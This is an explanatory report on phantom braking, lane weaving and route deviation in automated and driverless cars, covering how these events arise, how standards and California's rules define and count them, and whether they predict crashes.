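# Sudden braking, snaking and route deviation as warning signs of crashes in automated driving

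## What the three events are and how they arise

Sudden braking, snaking and route deviation are three kinds of unwanted behaviour in cars that steer and control their own speed. Such a car may slow sharply on an open road, weave from side to side in its lane, or take an exit its occupants never asked for, all without hitting anything. These events happen far more often than crashes, and most only frighten the people inside or delay them by a few minutes. Researchers and regulators are interested in them because they may be precursors, meaning that their occurrence raises the probability of a later crash. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, call them "micro accidents" and describe them as precursors of worse ones. They assume this rather than demonstrate it, since their material consists of 30-second video clips of the events,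 which cannot show what happened to the same cars later.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1 the software handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, and a human must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task within its limits, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over within its limits, which might be a particular city or kind of weather, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the driveway. It also describes the role the human is meant to have, so a driver who reads a phone while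 the software controls the speed is still the driver.

The SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance because they step in only for a moment and do not drive. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, nevertheless gives lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1 on a page for consumers, and the National Safety Council's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* counts emergency braking among the technologies that automate driving. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between the SAE scale and what drivers, manufacturers and policymakers understand by it. Xiang and colleagues' study also departs from SAE's definitions. They describe their clips as Level 3, but they selected footage in which the system drives and the driver only monitors, which is Level 2.

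In late 2026, the most important distinction is between a supervised Tesla and a driverless taxi. A privately owned Tesla with "Full Self-Driving" switched on can steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route across a city, but it is a Level 2 car and the owner has to supervise all of it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and then only as part of its own taxi fleet.

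That taxi fleet already runs without anyone supervising from inside the car. By early December it covered eight cities in Texas and Florida and had driven 10 million driverless miles, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting. Some of the taxis are Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. They entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, and the same day NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla certified the Cybercab under federal safety standards.

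Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, calculated that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, against 558,000 in Tesla's best week. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes Waymo's system as Level 4, with no human driver in the vehicle or at a remote desk. The service reached 14 cities in September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It has about 4,000 vehicles, and DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027.

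The companies disagree about whether one kind of car leads to the other. Waymo calls the attempt to develop a driver-assistance system into a self-driving one a "false summit", and Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the remark as aimed at Tesla. When one of the three events occurs in a supervised car, an attentive owner can end it by braking or taking the wheel, but the software in an empty taxi has to get out of the situation alone. Applying event counts from one kind of car to the other therefore needs justification.

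### From sensors to steering

These systems all run some version of the same sequence many times a second. Cameras record the car's surroundings, sometimes along with radar (which measures distance and speed by radio), lidar (which does so with laser light) or both. Perception software uses their readings to identify objects, their positions and speeds, and the shape of the lane. Localisation works out where the car is, often by matching sensor readings against a stored map. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning computes a suitable path and speed, and control converts these into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

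Waymo combines cameras, radar, lidar and detailed maps. Tesla uses cameras, and in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* the company's Ashok Elluswamy argues that a car can be safe without radar, lidar or detailed maps. Some newer systems combine several steps in a single neural network that turns images into a path, which makes it harder to tell at which step a mistake began.

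Errors pass from one stage of the driving system to the next. If perception misclassifies a shadow as a stopped car, the planner will compute a stop that is sensible for that input, and the brakes will carry it out correctly. The occupant notices only the sudden braking, which an error at any earlier stage could have caused.

Three features do most of the automated speed control and steering in ordinary cars. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows to keep a set gap behind the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of its lane. The consumer guide *Clearing the Confusion About Advanced Car-Safety Feature Names* explains that lane keeping assistance, by contrast, reacts only when the car approaches or crosses a line. Cruise control and lane centring running together make a basic Level 2 system. Automatic emergency braking is separate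 from both and can go months without acting, then brakes hard when a collision looks imminent. Since a car at any level can have it, a driver whose car brakes for no reason often cannot tell which system did it.

### Sudden braking

Phantom braking is sudden braking by an automated car with no obstacle or traffic reason for it. For example, the car might slow from 70 mph to 50 in a couple of seconds on a clear motorway, then speed up again.

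Unnecessary sudden braking usually starts with a false detection. Many automotive radars measure height poorly, so the echo from a bridge or an overhead sign can resemble the echo from a stopped vehicle. A camera system may mistake a shadow, or a lorry in the next lane on a bend, for something in the car's own path. Wrong predictions can also cause braking. For example, the software may brake when a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the line, because it wrongly predicts that the car will cut in. Misreading a speed limit can have the same effect.

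Sudden braking can also come from the opposite failure. Xiang and colleagues' "emergent braking" category covers cases in which the system fails to recognise a real obstacle and ends in a sharp stop just short of it. That braking is warranted but late. Software has to set some threshold of confidence before it brakes for an object. A lower threshold produces more phantom stops, and a higher one makes the car react late, or never, to some real objects. A manufacturer could therefore reduce phantom-braking complaints with a change that makes the car more dangerous.

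The plausible path to a crash is that a following driver runs into the back. How likely that is depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, the front one brakes, and the driver behind brakes just as hard and for just as long, but starts later by a reaction time τ. If the front car sheds a speed Δv in all, the gap between them shrinks by

gap lost = τ × Δv

If the front car loses 10 metres per second (22 mph) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 15 metres. At 30 metres per second (67 mph), a driver following one second behind starts with a gap of 30 metres and has 15 left. A driver half a second behind starts with 15 metres and just touches the front car. If the front car loses 25 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 37.5 metres and the driver one second behind hits it too. So a brief phantom slowdown is harmless in most traffic,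 but the danger rises when the car loses more speed or someone follows more closely. The calculation is the same whether or not the braking was warranted, though a following driver who can see the reason for it will probably react sooner.

Rear-end crashes stand out in the record of Waymo, the largest driverless fleet. Waymo publishes its crash counts beside an estimate of what average human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. Through June 2026 it had 82% fewer injury crashes overall but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, 88 against an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes are about a sixth of the expected human total and nearly half of Waymo's own. The reason could be that Waymo's cars brake abruptly and are hit from behind. The figures fit about as well with the explanation that a careful car can avoid most kinds of crash but can do little about a driver who runs into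 it at a red light, so rear-end crashes are what remains. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, and they do not show how many followed a hard stop.

### Snaking

To a passenger, snaking feels like riding with a sleepy driver. The car drifts towards one lane line, swings back past the middle and heads for the other, and the steering corrections never settle. A typical US motorway lane is 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.9, which leaves only about 0.9 metres on each side when the car is centred.

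Snaking can start in the steering controller. The simplest kind measures how far the car is from the centre of the lane and steers back in proportion. But the measurement takes time to arrive, and the car takes time to respond. If the total delay is half a second, a car correcting to the left is still steering left when it reaches the centre, so it overshoots and has to correct from the other side. With gentle steering, each swing is smaller than the last and the passengers feel nothing. A stronger correction, a longer delay or a higher speed can keep the swings from shrinking, or even make them grow.

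Poor lane lines produce much the same motion. Where the paint has faded, roadworks have left two sets of markings, or a lane widens at an exit, the software's estimate of the lane centre jumps about and the car follows it. Xiang and colleagues checked the cars' own displays for errors including misread lane lines and an obscured camera. If the markings are at fault, many cars with the same software should weave at the same place, whereas a car with a badly tuned controller should weave anywhere it reaches the speeds that trigger the problem. Lane keeping assistance can also bounce a car between the lines when the driver lets it wander, though SAE would not call that automated driving.

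Snaking could lead to a sideswipe with a vehicle alongside or a departure from the road, most plausibly on a bend or where the shoulder is narrow. Waymo's cars rarely crash in these ways. The company reports 12 lateral injury crashes against an expected 68, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against an expected 72. These figures don't measure how often its cars weave, and they exclude freeways, where weaving would be most dangerous because of the higher speeds.

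### Route deviation

A passenger who does not know the town may not notice a route deviation when the car misses a turn, the software computes a new route, and the trip takes a few minutes longer. Other deviations are obvious, as when the car goes straight on from a turn-only lane or swings left into the lanes of oncoming traffic.

A car may deviate from its route because its map is out of date, for example after a junction has changed or roadworks have closed a lane. The map may also be right but the car's estimated position on it wrong. Ordinary satellite positioning can err by several metres, which is more than the width of a lane, and by more among tall buildings, so without other sensors it cannot reliably distinguish a motorway from the service road beside it. Xiang and colleagues' scheme for labelling planning errors includes this sort of mistake, where a route ignores a ring road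 or an auxiliary road. Even when the map and position are both right, the planner may choose a lane badly, or too late to move across in traffic.

The danger of a wrong route comes from how the car gets onto it or back off it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that starts to correct its route three seconds before a fork has 90 metres to change lanes, but an unhurried lane change takes about five seconds. The car is likely to cut off another vehicle, brake hard in a live lane, or hit the barrier at the split. Driving against traffic is worse because the speeds of the two vehicles add up and the other driver does not expect it. Head-on crashes are too rare for comparison even in Waymo's record, which has 9 that set off an airbag against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

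### The question for the evidence

For each of the three events, the evidence needs to show whether it causes crashes, signals a weakness that also causes crashes, or does neither. A car that brakes suddenly for no real obstacle can directly cause a crash if another car is following too closely. A car that weaves on an empty road at night endangers nobody at the time, but if it weaves because it misreads lane lines, the weaving is a symptom of an error that might put the same car into a ditch on a later bend. A taxi that circles a block because its map is out of date may have no fault that could hurt anyone.

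What a manufacturer or regulator ought to do depends on whether the event causes crashes or is a symptom of an underlying weakness. If it causes them, reducing the number of events by any means will reduce crashes. If it is a symptom, a software update can remove the event without fixing the weakness, which then becomes harder to notice.

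## How an event is defined, detected and counted

Testing whether these events cause crashes or merely accompany them requires counting them, and the count depends on how an event is defined. Some definitions include a hard stop on an empty road, while others exclude it. Most definitions come from research on human drivers, which focused on near-collisions, and they work poorly when an automated car makes a driving error with no collision imminent.

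### Near-crashes and conflicts

Much of the vocabulary comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study. In a naturalistic study, volunteers make their usual trips in vehicles fitted with cameras and sensors. Reed (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, reports that Dingus and colleagues followed 100 cars for a year, over about two million miles, and observed 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less severe incidents, or about 11 near-crashes and 120 incidents for each crash. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred kinetic energy, including bumps never reported to the police. A near-crash required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, and an incident required a milder response that still went beyond normal driving. The researchers defined normal driving as control inputs within the 99 per cent confidence limit for those expected of the same vehicle or person.

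The International Organization for Standardization's *Naturalistic driving studies* (2018) gives researchers a common set of terms for coding driving recordings. It defines a conflict as a situation that ends in a crash or road departure, forces someone to take evasive action to avoid one, or brings the parties unsafely close. In a trajectory conflict, two parties are on course to collide, while in a proximity conflict they come dangerously close without being on course to collide. A single-vehicle conflict involves loss of control or closeness to the road edge. A safety-critical event is a conflict, or a linked series of conflicts, involving the vehicle that carries the recording equipment.

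These definitions exclude a lot of phantom braking. If a car slows from 70 mph to 50 with nobody near it and no loss of control, no safety-critical event has occurred. If a lorry is one second behind and its driver has to brake hard, the same behaviour becomes a trajectory conflict. Snaking inside the lane does not count as an event. A drift across the line counts only if another road user is close or the car risks leaving the road, and ISO defines the road's edge as the outside of the shoulder. A wrong turn is a conflict only if somebody is in the way. A count based on these definitions therefore depends on the surrounding traffic as much as on the car.

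Reed's report for Britain's Department for Transport, published by the research company TRL, adapts the 100-Car definitions into seven types of event for low-speed automated shuttles. These shuttles will run in such small numbers that their collisions alone cannot establish how safe they are. Four of the types involve other road users or objects: collision, near-collision, "safety critical event" and proximity conflict. Here "safety critical event" means only the tier just below a near-collision, whereas ISO uses it for the whole range. A non-conflict critical incident is any action by the vehicle that raises the risk without leading to one of those four. In the report's example, which is close to snaking, a shuttle veers over a broken white line into the oncoming lane and comes back, with no other vehicle around. Safety-relevant violations include running a red light and crossing double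 white lines. Road rule violations only obstruct other people, as when a vehicle stops in a yellow box junction or uses a bus lane without permission.

This scheme can cover phantom braking on an empty road and many route deviations, but not a wrong turn that breaks no rule. It is also vague, because it sets no threshold for "raises the risk". Reed gives no numerical limits for evasive manoeuvres either, on the grounds that they depend on the vehicle and its use.

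Sorting events by contact can miss injuries. In 2019 an automated shuttle in Utah made an unnecessary emergency stop and threw a passenger to the floor, bruising and cutting the passenger's face. Such a stop involves no collision, loss of control or road edge, so it is neither a conflict nor a crash under the ISO definitions.

Reed also had to decide which events count as harm (lagging measures) and which as warnings of harm (leading measures). Hard braking could be either, since it may indicate a fault in perception or planning but is also undesirable in itself. Reed proposes counting only police-reported collisions as lagging measures, and lesser events as leading measures if they are statistically associated with those collisions. That condition is important because someone then has to demonstrate the link. Elsewhere, however, the report defines leading measures as events that people "assume"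 to be precursors, which is a much weaker requirement.

*Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, uses one set of categories for crashes and near-crashes in both human and automated driving. It adopts the ISO definition of a conflict and describes each conflict in five layers: the parties, the general configuration, each party's manoeuvre, who initiated it, and the contributing factors. The initiator is the road user who first does something surprising, regardless of legal fault. If a car brakes suddenly and a tailgating driver hits it, the braking car is the initiator, although the law will usually blame the tailgater. Anyone who sorts crash records by legal fault will therefore tend to overlook phantom braking as a cause.

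### California's braking events

California defines a braking event by the car's motion. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to self-driving car companies, and its new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. Section 227.66 requires manufacturers to report any braking by an automated driving system that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph), at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That deceleration is about 0.51 g, or 0.51 times the acceleration due to gravity. The requirement applies on public roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Half a second at 5 m/s² slows a car by only 2.5 metres per second, so a car braking just above that threshold has to keep braking for about 0.6 seconds to qualify.

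For each event, the California DMV rule requires the company to report the time, place and vehicle, the speed lost, the hardest half-second of braking, the distance and closing speed to whatever triggered the braking, and the type of object the system perceived. One option for object type is "no recognized object", which is the closest the rule comes to a marker for phantom braking. This marker will miss many cases. If the software mistakes a bridge for a stopped lorry, for example, the report will list a vehicle. An outsider would have to look for odd patterns, such as repeated stops for "vehicles" at the same coordinates.

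In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV first proposed collecting events above 0.5 g in which the car lost 7 mph within one second, on any public road. It based this partly on research into human drivers. A 2018 review by Kamla and colleagues found that thresholds for hard braking in cities converge near 0.5 g, and in 2021 Mao and colleagues put the best cut-off for identifying problem drivers at 0.47 g. A cut-off that identifies bad human drivers may not identify bad software, because people mostly brake hard when they have reacted late, while software may brake hard when it doesn't need to.

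After industry comments, the California DMV rewrote the threshold and limited it to faster roads. It also dropped a requirement that companies applying to test without a driver explain the cause of each braking event. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department argued that the earlier version would have counted harmless manoeuvres and misled the public, and that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on a faster road. The second argument is sound, but the change also excludes city streets with a 25 or 30 mph limit.

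The rule covers few of the automated cars on the road. It requires reports only from companies with permits for testing, with or without a driver. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, lists braking reports under both kinds of testing but not under deployment, the stage after testing at which a company can run a commercial service. Companies at that stage report collisions, mileage, system failures and stranded vehicles. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) goes through the deployment rules section by section, and none of them concerns braking. The rule also excludes Level 2 cars, since it applies only to Levels 3 to 5. So there will be no braking reports from deployed robotaxis, or from private Teslas supervised by their owners. Monthly reporting began only on August 26, 2026, so even the test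 fleets have produced very little data.

The same rules ended the disengagement reports that California had required since 2014. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it. In 2025 the California DMV still planned to keep these reports and make them monthly instead of annual. The companies objected that test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that indicate no fault, and the department accepted this. The objection is fair, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more disengagements than a reckless one.

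Companies now report failures of the system that led a test driver to take over, and, for cars without a driver, cases in which a person had to move a stranded car. The California DMV expects these to be better indicators of safety, but they are narrower. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is weaving or heading for the wrong exit, the company has to report it only if the cause was a malfunction or degradation of the system. California has therefore given up an imperfect count of snaking and route deviation without creating a better one. The police may fill a little of this gap, though they can report only what they happen to see. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an autonomous car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the manufacturer must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV applies this to commercial fleets as well.

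The differences are easiest to see when the car misbehaves and nobody else is near:

| Scheme | Needless hard stop | Weaving over a lane line | Wrong turn that breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study | Not a near-crash | Not a near-crash | Not covered |
| ISO | Not a conflict | A conflict only if the car risks leaving the road | Not covered |
| Reed | Non-conflict critical incident | Non-conflict critical incident | Not covered |
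| California DMV braking rule | Reportable in testing, above the threshold, on roads of 35 mph or more | Not covered | Not covered |

### From sensor log to rate

Researchers cannot watch thousands of hours of recordings, so they begin with triggers, which are rules that a computer applies to the sensor data to pick out moments to review. Dotzauer, Stemmler and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors, crash causation and everyday driving*, describe the triggers for UDRIVE, a European study that recorded 87,871 hours of driving in 200 cars, lorries and scooters. One trigger was a time to collision (the gap to the other road user divided by the closing speed) below 1.5 seconds. Others were deceleration beyond 5.5 m/s², sideways acceleration above 0.75 g, and a swerve in which the car's rate of turn passed 4 degrees a second one way and then the other within 3 seconds. Each time a trigger was met,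 the software kept the recording from 30 seconds before to 10 seconds after.

Other researchers use different thresholds. Xiao, Geiger and colleagues, in *Detecting Hazardous Events*, propose 4 m/s² for braking and for sideways acceleration, and 0.9 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. UDRIVE's limit for jerk under braking was 1 g per second, about eleven times as high. Safe following distances also vary. For a car at 80 km/h behind one at 72 km/h, the UK Highway Code suggests 53 metres, while the formula from Xiao and colleagues gives about 10. They chose the smaller figure because drivers leave much smaller gaps than officially advised, so a cautious threshold would flag a lot of normal traffic. They also found that datasets of hazardous driving consist mostly of collisions and are labelled by different methods, which makes near misses hard to compare across datasets.

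A computer cannot tell from acceleration alone why a car braked, so trained reviewers watch the clips. UDRIVE planned to show them a random sample drawn from groups of similar clips, then weight the results by each clip's chance of selection. Suppose an automated fleet sets off 2,000 triggers, and reviewers judge that 60 of 400 randomly chosen clips show phantom braking. That is 15 per cent, so the best estimate for all 2,000 is 300 cases, with a range of about 240 to 360 from sampling error alone.

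The next step is to sort the clips into classes. In studies of human drivers, reviewers discard a hard stop with nothing in the way as a false alarm. In a study of automated cars, the same clip shows the phantom braking that researchers are looking for. The standard filter will therefore delete these events from a robotaxi's data unless researchers add a category for events without a conflict, as Reed does, or sort by what the car did, as Xiang and colleagues do with their four classes of micro accident.

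Reviewers also disagree with each other, and ISO recommends tested, standardised coding protocols for that reason. The usual check is to give two people the same clips and compare. Simple percentages flatter the result when most clips show nothing. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 clips as phantom braking, but only 5 of those clips are the same. They agree on 90 clips out of 100, which sounds good. Yet two people who each marked 10 clips at random would agree on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement, corrects for this:

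kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. For phantom braking, the disagreement is probably about whether there was a reason to brake, which is hard to judge from a forward camera if the cause was a car in the next lane.

Finally, researchers divide the count by the miles driven. The 300 estimated cases in 500,000 miles come to 0.6 per 1,000 miles. The mileage has to cover the same roads as the events, but in California it covers more. The California DMV requires monthly mileage for each test vehicle on all public roads together, while the braking events come only from roads with limits of 35 mph or more. Two companies' cars might each have one reportable event per 1,000 miles on such roads. If one company tests only there and the other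 does four fifths of its driving on slower streets, the published figures will yield one event per 1,000 miles for the first and one per 5,000 for the second.

An event rate does not show what makes events more likely. To find that out, researchers need to compare events with baselines, which are samples of ordinary driving. If 30 per cent of hard stops happen in rain, that is informative only if researchers also know how much of the driving happened in rain. UDRIVE prepared baselines for its safety-critical events but never used them. On strong advice from its advisory board, the project analysed few such events and did not estimate risk from them. Dotzauer and colleagues call safety-critical events the best available option for studying how crashes come about, but acknowledge that researchers are unsure whether these events follow the same patterns as crashes.

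### Looking for events nobody has defined

Because a trigger finds only the kinds of event its author thought of, UDRIVE's researchers also developed "probabilistic triggers". The researchers estimated how often combinations of values occur and flagged the rare ones, rather than setting a limit for each measurement. For example, moderate braking and moderate steering may each be common but unusual together. Dotzauer and colleagues describe the approach as new and not yet well established for this kind of data.

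An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, can extend the same idea to video. Engineers train it on footage of ordinary driving, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error serves as a score for how unfamiliar a scene is. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, provide a second score for unusual motion. The system flags moments when either score is high. In principle, this could detect a wrong-way turn without a specific rule for it.

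A system that scores how unusual driving data look can flag harmless events and miss dangerous ones. The first snow of winter would score high on video, while phantom braking on a clear motorway looks normal to a forward camera, and only the inertial data could reveal it. If the training footage includes cars that weave at a certain junction, the system may treat weaving there as normal. People still have to watch the footage it flags.

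### Three worked examples

The three events leave very different traces in an accelerometer's record. The figures here are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

A car that loses 10 mph (4.5 metres per second) over 3 seconds decelerates at 1.5 m/s², or about 0.15 g. A car that loses 20 mph in one second decelerates at 8.9 m/s², or about 0.91 g, close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. California's braking threshold of 0.51 g includes the second car but excludes the first, even though the first loses more than the required 3 metres per second. It also excludes a car that slows from 70 mph to 50 mph over two seconds, a deceleration of 0.46 g.

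That miss is a problem because a follower who brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds late loses 13 metres of gap whether the vehicle ahead loses the 20 mph in one second or two. The one-second stop is still worse in practice, since few drivers will brake at 0.91 g to match it. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 g would catch all three cases, but it would also catch practically every stop at a traffic light, since a car that stops from 30 mph in six seconds already averages 0.23 g. A better detector would use a low threshold and then check the context, such as whether there was a vehicle ahead, a bend or a lower speed limit.

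Now suppose a car sways 0.3 metres to either side of the lane centre, once every five seconds (a frequency of 0.2 Hz). For a smooth sway of amplitude A and frequency f, the largest sideways acceleration is

peak acceleration = A × (2πf)² = 0.3 × (2π × 0.2)² ≈ 0.47 m/s² ≈ 0.05 g

Ordinary triggers would not detect this snaking. To reach UDRIVE's limit of 0.75 g at the same frequency, the car would have to swing 4.7 metres to either side, in a lane 3.7 metres wide. Its rate of turn and jerk are also too low. At 30 metres per second, the rate of turn peaks near 0.9 degrees a second, against a limit of 4. The jerk peaks near 0.6 m/s³, below even the low limit from Xiao and colleagues.

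Snaking is commonly measured by the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, which is A/√2 for a sway of amplitude A, or about 0.21 metres in this example. Time to line crossing, the distance from the wheel to the line divided by the sideways speed, shows how close the car comes to leaving its lane. With 0.9 metres to spare on each side, the shortest time is about 2.3 seconds. If the sway doubles to 0.6 metres, the standard deviation doubles to 0.42 metres and the shortest time drops to about 0.9 seconds, while the peak acceleration is still only 0.1 g. Xiao and colleagues describe a simpler measure from work on lane-keeping assistance, which flags a car that strays beyond a set distance from the lane centre.

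Lane position is usually measured by a camera that finds the painted lines. Where the paint is faded, the measurement is poor and snaking is likely. If the car weaves because it misjudges where the lane is, its own log may show it in the middle the whole time. An independent camera or a precise map would avoid that problem.

Route deviation leaves no distinctive trace in acceleration. A car that moves one lane over in five seconds to take an exit reaches a sideways acceleration of just under 0.1 g, whether the exit is right or wrong. To detect a wrong exit, researchers have to compare the planned route with the one the car took. This comparison misses errors in the plan itself. If the plan sends a car straight on from a turn-only lane and the car follows it, the two routes match, so finding the error takes video or a map that includes the traffic rules. Satellite positions alone are too coarse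 for this.

Miles are a poor denominator for wrong turns, since a car on a long motorway has few chances to make one. If a service makes 6 wrong turns in 400 trips, with ten junctions on each trip, its rate is 15 per 1,000 trips, or 1.5 per 1,000 junctions. If the service expands and its trips include twice as many junctions, the rate per trip will double although the software is no worse at choosing a turn.

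## Why a lesser event might foretell a crash

The worst crashes are so rare that a regulator has reason to look at an automated car's hard stops and wrong turns as well. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one in about 92 million miles, and a fleet has to drive much further than that before its own record gives a reliable estimate of its death rate.

### How long the wait is

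Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how much further. Suppose a car has the same small probability F of a death in every mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. A fleet as dangerous as F would have only that chance of a clean record, so a clean record rules out a rate of F or worse with confidence

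C = 1 − R^n, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95 per cent and F at 1.09 per 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, at 3.9 million driverless miles a week, would take about 16 months. But the calculation assumes that nobody dies, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. It also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, while companies keep changing the software.

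It takes longer to support a stronger claim, such as that a fleet's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate. That takes about 5 billion miles, or 24 years at Waymo's pace, and even then the test has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

The number of events needed, 96, is the same for any kind of event, so more common events require less driving. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so recording 96 crashes would take about 50 million miles. At the invented rate of 0.6 phantom brakings per 1,000 miles from the earlier example, recording 96 would take 160,000 miles, which Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would drive in under three days.

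Those three days would give a good estimate of how often the cars brake for nothing. To get from there to crashes, one needs two more quantities:

crash rate = (event rate × probability that an event leads to a crash) + rate of crashes with no such event beforehand

If nobody knows the middle probability to within a factor of ten, the estimate of crashes due to phantom braking is just as uncertain, however many events the researchers count. Theories of precursors are mostly attempts to estimate that probability, or at least to show that it is stable enough to use.

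Some engineers think Kalra and Paddock's calculation is unrealistic because it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. A contributor to a system safety mailing list made this argument in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025. The contributor argues that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions that give some confidence before the first trip, so it is better to ask how much the failure-free miles add. The contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that initial confidence. Evidence from lesser events could supply some of it, if those events are in fact linked to crashes.

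### Heinrich's triangle

The oldest argument for the link comes from factories. In 1929, H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company complained that insurers' accident codes recorded which machine hurt a worker but not why. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he separated the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, a worker's unsafe practice is the cause, the resulting collision with a fixed object is the accident and the broken arm is the injury. On this view, the same cause can lead to the same accident many times, and how badly anyone gets hurt is a matter of luck.

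Heinrich estimated in a 1931 book that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Others drew the ratio as a triangle, and many safety managers came to believe that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the book's four editions and found little evidence for the numbers. In the first edition, the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". The second changed this to "of the same kind", and the third added "and involving the same person", but neither mentioned new data. Nobody can check the original records. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, told Manuele that he had only the earlier books to work from. A "major injury" also meant any case reported to an insurer or the state, which would include many cuts and sprains, so the 1 in the ratio should not be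 read as a death.

The ratio also depends on the kind of accident. Manuele imagines a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. Heinrich's figures would give the worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury. Car crashes vary too, since a bump from behind in slow traffic is far less likely to kill someone than a drift into oncoming traffic. ISHN's *A new view of the great safety pyramid*, a trade-press summary of work by Rebbitt, reports that ratios vary widely among industries and even within one company, though Rebbitt does not think this makes the concept wrong. The sensible fix is to estimate a separate ratio for each type of event and each type of road, but each ratio would then be based on fewer crashes.

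Manuele's more damaging objection is that minor and severe accidents have different causes. In his experience, serious injuries often come from unusual combinations of failures that rarely occur in minor accidents. He also cites US insurance data showing that between 1999 and 2003, claims over $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims under $2,000. This is good evidence against the idea that severe injuries fall in proportion to minor ones. It does not show that the two are unrelated, since both fell, and the figures combine every kind of work injury.

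In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, defenders of the triangle reply that critics take Heinrich too literally and that most big accidents offer earlier chances to correct the hazard. Manuele concedes that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when a lot of energy is involved, as with powered vehicles, and a car on a motorway meets that condition.

An automated fleet also fits Heinrich's premise better than his factories did. He is unlikely to have found 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person. But a thousand robotaxis running one version of the software are, in effect, the same driver, and if the software misclassifies a certain kind of shadow as a lorry, it will do so in every car. One version can, however, contain many unrelated faults, so a count of phantom braking may provide no information about the fault that eventually kills somebody.

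Even an accurate ratio would not guarantee a warning. Heinrich wrote that a careless act happens about 300 times before a serious injury results. If each event has an independent 1 in 330 chance of causing a serious injury, the first such injury has a 26 per cent chance of occurring within the first 100 events, so someone who waits for 300 events before acting will often act too late.

### Hydén's pyramid

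Traffic researchers developed a similar idea with better data. Christer Hydén and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden began work in the 1970s on a method for counting conflicts at junctions. In 1987 Hydén drew traffic as a pyramid, which Laureshyn and Várhelyi describe in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018). Ordinary encounters between road users make up the wide base. Above them come potential, slight and serious conflicts, then accidents, with fatal ones at the top. If researchers know how frequency falls as severity rises, they can in theory count the common events and calculate how often the rare ones happen.

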